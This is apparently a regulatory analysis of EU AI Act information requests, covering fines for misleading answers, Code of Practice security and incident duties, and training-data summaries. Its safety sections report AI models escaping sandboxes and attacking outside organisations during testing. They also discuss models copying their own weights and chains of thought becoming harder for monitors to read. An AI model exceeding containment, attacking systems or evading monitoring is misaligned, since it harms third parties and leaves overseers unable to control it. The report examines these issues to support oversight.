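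The court rejected Meta's challenges. When the Commission made the request, it only had to reasonably suppose that the documents would help it establish whether the suspected infringement had taken place. It did not have to know that every document would be useful. The court also accepted the safeguards for sensitive personal information. Meta could place such documents in a virtual data room, where a small Commission team would examine them with Meta's lawyers present before adding any relevant ones to the case file. These safeguards followed an earlier interim order in which the court's president had partly suspended the request.

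The judgments suggest that an AI developer will rarely defeat a request merely by showing that it is burdensome. Orrick warns that in competition cases, "any additional information" can mean hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts. But the judgments apply less directly to the AI Act than *Orkem* does. The Commission was investigating specific suspected infringements by Meta, so it could judge whether a search term was relevant to them. A similar search of an AI company's records in a routine compliance check would be harder to defend as necessary. Meta also appealed to the Court of Justice, so the General Court's judgments were not final.

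#### Confidential material and legal advice

AI companies' answers may contain trade secrets, such as a model's architecture or weaknesses in its security. Article 78 requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it.

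The confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can do with an answer but do not entitle a provider to withhold one. If providers could refuse to describe their security because the information was secret, most questions under Article 55 would be pointless. A provider should supply the information and identify the confidential parts. If, during formal proceedings, it ignores an instruction to identify them, the Commission may assume that nothing is confidential.

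The Commission may disclose confidential information that it needs to prove an infringement. Another company that receives preliminary findings may also get access to documents in the case file through outside lawyers and technical experts, who must agree not to pass them on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact these documents if disclosure would do too much harm.

Legal advice has stronger protection. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice recognised legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers from the Commission. According to Orrick, privilege covers communications with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the communications relate to litigation. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals* (2010), the Court confirmed that privilege does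 not cover communications with in-house lawyers.

Privilege would very likely also apply to requests under the AI Act, because the Court based it on principles common to the member states' legal systems. But its scope may be narrower than American developers expect. US law often protects advice from a company's own lawyers or from a California law firm, but EU competition law does not give it the same protection. An internal legal memo about whether to report an incident might therefore be available to the Commission. The Commission can also penalise a company for wrongly withholding a document that it called privileged without good grounds.

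### Fines for misleading answers so far

The AI Office has not announced any fine for a bad answer. The nearest precedents come mainly from merger control, where the Commission relies on companies for much of what it knows about a planned takeover. EU merger law caps fines for incorrect or misleading information at 1 percent of turnover for each infringement.

The largest of these fines went to Facebook. When it bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million, half for misleading information in the merger notification and half for repeating it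 in reply to a request for information.

That reply answered a simple request, which Facebook could have left unanswered without breaking the rules on information requests. But it could not lawfully give a misleading reply. Nor could an AI company that answered the August letters, even if replying was voluntary.

In 2019, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million over its takeover of LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades. General Electric had stated that it was not developing a more powerful offshore turbine than the one it already sold. The Commission learned from someone outside the company that General Electric was offering such a turbine to customers. The fine was for a statement in the merger notification rather than in a reply to a request, so the case is a less direct precedent than Facebook's.

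In 2021, the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, €7.5 million. Merck had promised to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business so that the Commission would approve its takeover of the company. Sigma-Aldrich failed to disclose a research project closely linked to the business for sale, including in replies to the Commission's requests. If the Commission had not found out, the buyer might have received a less competitive business than the one the Commission had approved.

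In September 2025, the Commission fined Eurofield, a French synthetic turf company, about €172,000 for an incomplete reply to a request for information in an antitrust investigation. In other competition cases, the Commission has increased the main fine for failure to cooperate, generally by 10 to 30 percent according to Orrick.

The Facebook and General Electric cases are useful comparisons because the Commission learned the truth from later events or from outsiders. The AI Office could likewise discover a misleading answer through a whistleblower or its own tests. But the fines in those cases are a poor guide to a possible fine under the AI Act, where the maximum for a misleading answer is three times as high a percentage of turnover.

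By the end of 2025, the Commission had not fined any company under the DSA for a bad answer to an information request. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for three other breaches: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, a lack of transparency in its advertising repository and a failure to give researchers access to public data (EU Reporter, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

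## What do the safety and security questions ask for?

The Commission has described nine subjects of its safety and security questions, five from August and four from the autumn. All nine relate to Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission has not said which duty each question relates to, but most subjects match a particular part of the Code of Practice.

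| Subject of the question | Duty in Article 55(1) | Where the Code covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by people or AI | (d) Cybersecurity | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 |
| Physical security | (d) Cybersecurity | Appendix 4.2 |
| Access for outside evaluators | (a) Model evaluation | Measure 3.5, Appendix 3.5 |
| Outside safety recommendations | (b) Risk assessment and mitigation | Measures 1.1, 2.1 and 7.2 |
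| Monitoring of use after release | (b) and (c) | Measure 3.5 |
| Number of incidents | (c) Incident reporting | Commitment 9 |
| Effects in the EU | (b) and (c) | Measure 9.2 |
| Changes to risk assessment | (b) Risk assessment and mitigation | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 |
| Models that are harder to monitor | (a) and (b) | Measure 7.5 |

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act is short and general. For example, it requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but does not define "adequate". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments, most of them with more specific measures.

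### What the AI Office should already have

Signatories should already have given the AI Office much of what the August letters asked about. Each signatory's Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risk across its models. It defines levels of dangerous capability, called systemic risk tiers, and the safeguards the company will need at each one. A second document, the Model Report, explains why the company considers a particular model's risks acceptable.

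A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it. The Model Report is due by the time the company releases the model. The Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies file these documents and incident reports through the EU SEND platform.

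The AI Office can therefore compare a reply with what the company filed earlier. It can also ask for records that signatories must keep but do not routinely send, such as detailed descriptions of a model's architecture and tests.

The Code is voluntary, so a gap in these documents is not automatically a breach of the Act. But a company that relies on the Code to prove compliance and has not followed it needs other proof.

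### Theft and physical security

A thief would mainly want a model's parameters, also called its weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal specifying the attackers its defences must withstand. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government. Samwald and colleagues define the outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include employees, spies and AI models, since a model could copy its own weights out of secure storage.

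The Code requires companies to consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do, but it does not expressly require protection against hackers who work for a government. The more capable a model is, the harder it is to argue that no government would try to steal it. A Security Goal that left out state hackers would be an obvious gap in a leading developer's reply.

The Code also lists specific defences. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. At least every six months, they must check which people and software have access. They must run a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to stop it from copying itself. A company may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify this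 in the Model Report.

Sandboxes connect the August question to the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc recounts. Attacking another organisation is different from stealing weights, but a sandbox that fails to prevent the first may also fail to prevent the second. (Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing.)

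Older models may be exempt from these measures. Signatories do not have to apply the security commitment to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Article 55 contains no such exemption, but the Commission accepted the Code with this one.

Physical security is part of the same duty. Developers must limit entry to data centres and other sensitive sites to staff who need it, and regularly inspect those sites for unauthorised people or devices. They could answer a question about this with access lists and inspection records. Developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, which the AI Office generally cannot question about a developer's compliance. The developer must get the records itself, so its contract with the cloud company should give it a right to them.

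### An example: how does a company protect its weights?

Suppose the AI Office asks a signatory how it prevents theft of its newest model's weights. The company could send:

- its Security Goal and the security part of its Model Report;
- the register of places where it stores the weights;
- a list of the people and software with access, and the date of the last check;
- a description of its encryption and sandboxes;
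- the latest report from its red team (specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) and a record of the repairs that followed.

The AI Office could use these papers to check whether the Security Goal covers insiders and AI models, whether the company has addressed every listed defence, and whether the last access check is more than six months old. It could also look for contradictions. If the register lists twelve storage sites and the encryption records cover ten, the company has to explain the other two. If the red team managed to copy the weights in March, the papers should include evidence of a repair and a second test.

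But the papers cannot show that the register is complete, because an engineer may have made a copy that nobody recorded. They also cannot show that the alerts work today or that the red team tried hard enough. A company may report that it has detected no thefts because its defences are excellent or because it is bad at detecting thefts.

The AI Office has no direct power to settle these points by inspecting the company's systems or interviewing its engineers. The Commission's own tests could show whether a model can escape from a sandbox, but not who can enter the data centre. The Office can reduce uncertainty by asking for material that is hard to tidy up in advance, such as complete access logs for a week it chooses.

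### Outside evaluators and recommendations

Article 55 requires providers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods but does not mention outside testers. The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

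After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. This must include access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who tests only the public version may find that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not learn whether it could help if someone removed the safeguards.

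The Model Report should explain the choice of evaluators, describe their access, and include any available reports from them. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Three days with the public version would be too little access, even if the evaluator found nothing wrong. A contract that let the company suppress an evaluator's findings would also raise doubts, because the Code normally lets a company delay publishing findings from post-release evaluations by no more than 30 business days.

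The question about outside safety recommendations has the weakest basis in Article 55, which does not oblige a company to follow an outsider's advice. The closest requirement is the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under the Code, a company's Framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. The Model Report must explain whether outside evaluators influenced the decision on that model. Companies must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel when they identify risks.

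A good answer would be a log of recommendations with the company's reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. The company is free to reject advice, but if it cannot show that anyone considered a serious warning, the AI Office could reasonably doubt that the company's risk assessment was complete.

### Monitoring after release

Companies must assess the risks from a model's use as well as its development, so this duty continues after release. Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the company withdraws the model from the market. Companies must monitor the model in their own products. The Code also suggests other methods, such as setting up anonymous reporting channels, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

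A company could answer with its monitoring plan and some results, such as the number of accounts it suspended for attempted cyberattacks. Gaps are most likely where the company does not run the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with them on their own computers and has to rely on public sources and reports from others. An answer that described only how the developer monitors its own chatbot could leave out much of the model's use.

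### Counting and reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this, which run from when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider must report an incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
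| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code allows a later first report only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

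If a model broke into another company's servers on 1 June and its developer found out on 20 June, the first report would be due on 25 June, more than three weeks after the attack. To check whether the report was on time, the AI Office needs to know when the developer's staff first learned of the attack, so emails and security alerts from those weeks could matter more than the report itself.

In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, a wider category than serious incidents. A model that left its sandbox but did no harm may have caused only a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses, but companies must consider them when identifying risks. A company with a complete internal log could answer the Commission's question. If a company could count only the cases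 it had already reported, it probably was not tracking the others properly.

An ordinary incident report may not contain enough information to answer the question about effects in the EU. The Code requires the report to identify the victim or affected group, but does not specifically require the victim's location. To answer, a company has to trace which systems the model reached and who owns them. It may not know if the logs no longer exist. The Code calls for companies to keep records before an incident happens, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite the information.

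Signatories also recognise in the Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, although the Commission can still use the facts in a report to help show that a safeguard was inadequate.

### Changing the risk assessment

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples. Such events may also require the signatory to reassess its Framework. Each update must include a dated list of changes, so a signatory could answer the Commission's question by sending that list with the old and new versions.

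A developer might argue in its Model Report that a model with strong hacking skills is safe to test because it cannot reach the internet. If the model then reaches the internet, that argument fails, and leaving the report unchanged would be a clear gap. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The answers to this question may therefore be among the most important if the Commission opens proceedings.

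The Code's examples include incidents involving a "similar model". After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, other signatories with comparable models had reason to check whether their own reports made the same assumptions about containment. The AI Office could ask any of these signatories what it changed, even if it had no incident of its own.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, but this works only if people can understand the reasoning and it reflects what the model is doing. The Code requires Model Reports to describe important changes in the risk landscape, and one of its examples is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. For signatories, the Commission's question therefore has a firmer basis in the Code than in the general wording of Article 55.

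A useful answer would compare how well the company's monitors work on an older model and a newer one. The company could stage cases of misbehaviour by each model and measure the share that the monitors catch. If that share fell from 95 percent for the older model to 70 percent for the newer one, the company would need to explain which other safeguards compensate. The Code requires companies to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their safety case depends on it. A Model Report that relied on monitoring would therefore be incomplete without a test of the monitors.

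### Companies that have not signed

In its answers to common questions about signing the Code, the European Commission says it expects companies that don't sign to report the measures they have taken. It suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. A company that declined to sign may therefore still have to go through the Code point by point.

In its July 2025 guidelines, quoted by the law firm Skadden (2025), the Commission offers signatories of the code of practice "increased trust" and warns that other companies may receive "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access". It says it knows less about how non-signatories comply, so it typically needs more detail from them, including about changes to their models.

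For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It promised some leeway to companies that could not carry out every measure immediately after signing, and gave cybersecurity as an example of work that takes time. A company that signed in August 2025 would struggle to justify needing that leeway a year later.

Suppose xAI, which signed the safety chapter, and Meta, which did not, each took eight days to report a serious cyberattack. xAI would have missed the Code's five-day deadline and could no longer cite the Code as proof of timely reporting. Meta never accepted that deadline, but it would have to explain why eight days was not an "undue delay", and the AI Office would probably compare that with the Code's five days.

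Signing does not protect a company from questions after something goes wrong, as the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show.

### How well do developers meet these duties?

There is little public evidence on how AI companies' practices compare with the Code's safety and security measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures with what companies were already doing, but it was published in July 2025, a month before the duties applied. It can help show which measures had precedents in the industry, but not whether any company has since complied. No comparable public study appears to cover 2026.

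Outsiders cannot see the main evidence. The AI Office receives full Frameworks and Model Reports, but signatories are only required to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their security if published.

Over the summer, containment failed at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models attacked four outside organisations. The public cannot tell how often containment fails without knowing how many tests ran without a breach and how many breaches nobody noticed. The two companies may also look worse than competitors that searched less carefully or disclosed less. The closest thing to an official assessment is an unconfirmed Euronews report that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

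### Relying on companies' own word

In an open letter to the European Council, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Claims about computing power are especially important because the amount used in training largely determines which companies have duties under Article 55.

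The critics have good grounds for concern, because under the Code a company sets its own Security Goal, defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It needs independent security reviews only if its in-house expertise is inadequate. Virkkunen said in October that a company should not market a system it considers very dangerous, Inside IT reported. The Code similarly allows signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

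The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. However, the Code does contain some checks on companies' claims. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Companies can also arrange for outside evaluators to tell the Office directly what access they were given.

These checks are most useful for claims about what a model can do, because the AI Office can read the samples and have the model retested. They are much less useful for claims about what happened inside a company, such as how many sandbox breaches its staff noticed. Most of the autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about such events.

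## What do the copyright and transparency questions ask for?

The copyright and transparency questions concern the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. A provider would answer them mainly from its technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. The Act requires providers to publish only the summary, so nearly all outside evidence on compliance is about that document.

### Technical documentation

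Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the model's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power and energy used in training. A provider must also state how much data it used, where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources.

The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice turns this list into a form, which signatories complete for each model and keep for ten years after the model's release. The form separates the items meant for the AI Office from those meant for national authorities and for companies that build on the model. Authorities receive their items only on request, so some providers may not have shown the form to any regulator before August 2026.

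Wilson Sonsini advises providers to check that their compliance documents are "complete, up to date, and internally consistent". Consistency is easy to get wrong because the documentation contains precise figures where the public summary gives only ranges. If a company reports under 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text data in its summary and 14 trillion in its documentation, the AI Office can tell without testing the model that one figure is wrong.

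### The copyright policy

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and comply with opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, but rightsholders can opt out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving their rights, for example in a machine-readable form if the work is online. Under the Act's recitals, the requirement applies wherever the training takes place, so a Californian developer cannot rely on American copyright law alone.

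The best-known way to opt out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) which pages to leave alone. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals. They also promise to:

- put their policy in a single document and carry it out;
- not bypass paywalls and similar technical barriers when crawling;
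- exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works;
- give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so a photographer who uses one to block a crawler does not protect copies of the same pictures on other sites. A company could obey every robots.txt file and still train on those copies. The AI Office could usefully ask what other signals a company looks for and what it does with data that others collected.

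### What the summary must contain

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began. The summary must cover all data used at every stage of training, from the initial training on large amounts of text to later fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects the data.

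| Part of the template | What the provider must disclose | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model name, EU release date, any model it modifies | Exact |
| Amount of data | A range each for text, images, audio and video | For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| General characteristics | Types of content, languages, latest collection date | General description, with a month and year |
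| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | "Large" means over 3% of the public data of that type |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences, and for what type of content | No names |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known | Otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, their behaviour, the period, the kinds of site and a list of domains | Top 10% of domains by amount of content |
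| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | General description |
| AI-generated data | Models that produced it | Names, if those models are on the market |
| Other sources | Offline material, data that people created or labelled | Narrative description |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | General description |

Rightsholders would probably learn the most from the list of domains. A domain is a site's basic address, such as example.com. If a company's crawlers gathered training material from two million domains, it would have to list 200,000 of them. It can provide the list as a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up with the same crawl would list only 1,000.

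How to rank the domains is less clear. Under the template, the list should be representative across types of content "where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that this leaves open whether companies should take the top 10 percent for each type or for all types together, and how they should measure size. Video files are much larger than text, so a single ranking by file size could fill the top places with video sites and push out newspapers.

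The list also covers only websites that the provider scraped itself or had someone else scrape. The copies of large parts of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl gives away count as a public dataset. A provider that trains on them has to name and link to the dataset, but does not have to list the websites in it. Rightsholders can still look for their sites in Common Crawl's records if they know which version the provider used.

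Providers must publish the summary by the day they release the model in the EU, both on their official website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further, they should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it significantly.

### What a provider may keep secret

The template lets a company withhold the exact mix of its sources, the names of those who license data to it, private datasets that are not publicly known, and its methods of selecting data. The company also does not have to identify individual works. For websites below the 10 percent cut-off, the European Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

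A company probably also cannot leave a required field empty by calling the answer a trade secret. According to the notice, the Commission weighed trade secrets against the public's interests when it decided which details to require, which is why the template asks for less detail about licensed data than about public datasets. The Act requires providers to follow the template, so a company that withheld its list of domains would in effect be redoing that balancing in its own favour. The company could still ask a court to rule that the Commission struck the wrong balance.

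### An example: OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, nine days after the first letters and one day before the model's EU release. It follows the template's order, and some of its answers are full while others give little detail.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | GPTBot, its purpose, how it treats robots.txt and paywalls, a link to details | Nothing obvious |
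| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | The version, a link, any large image, audio or video datasets |
| Most relevant domains | Categories, such as research repositories and government resources | The domain names |
| Licences | "Other", with a note on broad partnerships | A yes or no |
| AI-generated data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Names of any third-party models on the market |
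| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" several kinds of filter | Which measures OpenAI used |

The clearest shortcoming is that OpenAI gives a description instead of the list of domain names the template asks for. A newspaper publisher can learn from the description that GPTBot visits "community and general-interest sites", but not whether its own site was among the main sources.

The entry on public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI ticked boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named none. The template lets it leave out a dataset that makes up no more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. To leave out every image dataset under this rule, OpenAI would need to have used at least 34, since 33 datasets of 3 percent each add up to only 99 percent, and the same applies to audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many, but the AI Office could reasonably ask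 about it.

Some of OpenAI's answers are hard to interpret. It says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, and it does not explain who did the crawling before then. For the latest date of collection, it gives "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which would be true even if it had collected other data afterwards. It answers "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but names ChatGPT and Codex among the products whose user data it may have used. OpenAI may have read the question about interactions as referring only to GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release.

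The summary is also relevant to OpenAI's copyright policy. OpenAI uses a list from the US Trade Representative as a signal to avoid piracy sites. The Code refers to sites that courts and authorities in Europe have identified, so the AI Office might want to know whether OpenAI checks European lists too.

The developers of Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gave a fuller answer. They filled in every field and stated where one did not apply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) scored it at 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness, and recommended it as an example for other providers. The developers also had an easier task than OpenAI. The paper marked usefulness as not applicable in the sections on private, scraped, user and AI-generated data, which suggests that Apertus relied mainly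 on public datasets.

### How many companies published summaries before the letters?

In the first months after August 2025, the leading developers published almost nothing using the template. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, reproduced everything it found on the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). It found one short passage from each company. OpenAI mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and trainers, but didn't name a single source.

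In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched model pages, company websites and technical reports for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four labelled summaries from other developers, for SmolLM, Apertus, Bielik and Bria, and a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4. In that file, Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

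Many more summaries appeared as the Commission's enforcement powers approached. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before those powers took effect. The gap was much shorter for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was published on 9 July and has a summary dated 23 July, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

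The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published a wider count on 7 August. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers 39 public summaries, 38 of which the lab had graded. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler, which makes it harder for a website's owner to block it. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary.

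Euractiv covered these findings the same day under a headline about "half-hearted data disclosures". Later that month, in its report on the Commission's letters, it wrote that many developers had so far given only sketchy information or none.

The researchers score up to 242 points and treat the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more. A company can therefore get a lower grade for omitting something it had no duty to disclose. The missing domain lists are stronger evidence of a breach, because the template requires them from any provider that trained on websites it crawled.

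### Have more summaries appeared since August?

By early December, the tracker on AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, about twice as many as in August. They include the one for GPT-6 Astra and summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, three Chinese companies absent from the August count.

The letters may have contributed to this, since Chinese companies and developers without a summary were among the recipients. But companies also released new models during the autumn, and the lab kept searching for documents it had missed. Some of the additions are for old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2. Without knowing who received a letter and when each summary first appeared, nobody outside the Commission can tell how many summaries were published because of the letters.

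The number of summaries has grown more than their quality has improved. The tracker gives every graded OpenAI summary, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's and Meta's summaries receive a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The highest grades still go to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one, up from 20 in August. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some may not need a separate document, because the template allows one summary to cover several models if its contents would be identical. The list may also be incomplete, since it has no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers that do not appear among the published summaries either.

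### What the AI Office can decide

The AI Office can decide whether a company has a copyright policy and has published a summary, and whether both meet the Act's requirements. It can check whether the company filled in the template correctly and require corrections, and the Commission can impose a fine. The Office could, for instance, tell a provider that it cannot describe categories of websites instead of listing domains. It had not announced any such finding by early December.

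The AI Office cannot decide whether a company infringed the copyright in a particular book or photograph. The Act's recitals rule out a "work-by-work assessment" of training data, and the European Commission says the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content. National courts decide those disputes under copyright law. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society that had sued OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorised. That judgment, which OpenAI could appeal, did not depend on the AI Act.

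If a company promises in its policy to obey robots.txt, the AI Office could ask for the crawler's settings and logs to check whether it does so. The office could do this without deciding whether any particular page was protected or whether copying it was lawful. An author who wants those questions answered has to go to court or try mediation. The summary may help the author decide whether a case is worth bringing, and EU law also allows courts to order an alleged infringer to disclose some information.

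### Objections from rightsholders and campaigners

In July 2025, a coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and other rightsholders said that the Code, the guidelines and the template failed to protect their rights meaningfully. One common complaint is that the template does not reveal whether a company used a particular work. The Commission replies in its notice that the Act requires a "summary", which should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and that a list of works would go beyond this. That is a fair reading of the law, but it gives individual authors little more than hints about whether their work was used.

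Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission replaced precise figures on the size and make-up of datasets with broad ranges. The ranges are so broad that a company with 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one with 100 trillion. The Commission answers that the exact mix of data is commercially sensitive and that rightsholders do not need it to exercise their rights. This is more convincing for the total amount of text than for the sources, since the total is of little use to a publisher, which would gain a great deal from learning that its own site was a major source.

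The treatment of licensed data has a similar weakness. The Commission requires few details because the rightsholders, as parties to the licences, already know about them. But a publisher may hold the right to license books by thousands of authors, who may not know what it has licensed.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped it. The technical documentation covers some of this, since it must explain how a provider chose and cleaned its data, but only regulators can see it. Researchers who want to examine those choices still depend on what the provider chooses to disclose.

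### Objections from developers

Developers' main objection is that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI has made this argument in court against a similar Californian law, known as AB 2013. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company claims that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. A federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

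The American case cannot determine what the EU may require, but EU law also protects trade secrets. The Commission responds that the template already leaves out the most sensitive details. Open Future argues that even full summaries would reveal no secrets, because the large developers all train on essentially the same public data. It expects their lists of top domains to be nearly identical.

Nobody can test that prediction until at least two large developers publish their lists. If Open Future is right, developers have little commercial reason to withhold them. But if the lists differ a lot, a company could learn something useful from a competitor's, which would make the trade-secret argument stronger than Open Future allows.

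A list of domains could also help rightsholders sue. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggest in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that developers have become more secretive about their data partly to avoid liability. The risk of lawsuits is a weak objection to the summary, because the Act's recitals list helping rightsholders enforce their rights as one of the summary's purposes.

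According to the same article, wealthy companies can write good summaries if small teams and open-source developers can, which is its response to the complaint that summaries are too much work. A company that draws on scraped pages, licensed archives, user data and AI-generated text has more to describe than the Apertus team did, but it must already record much of this information for its technical documentation.

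### Open-source and older models

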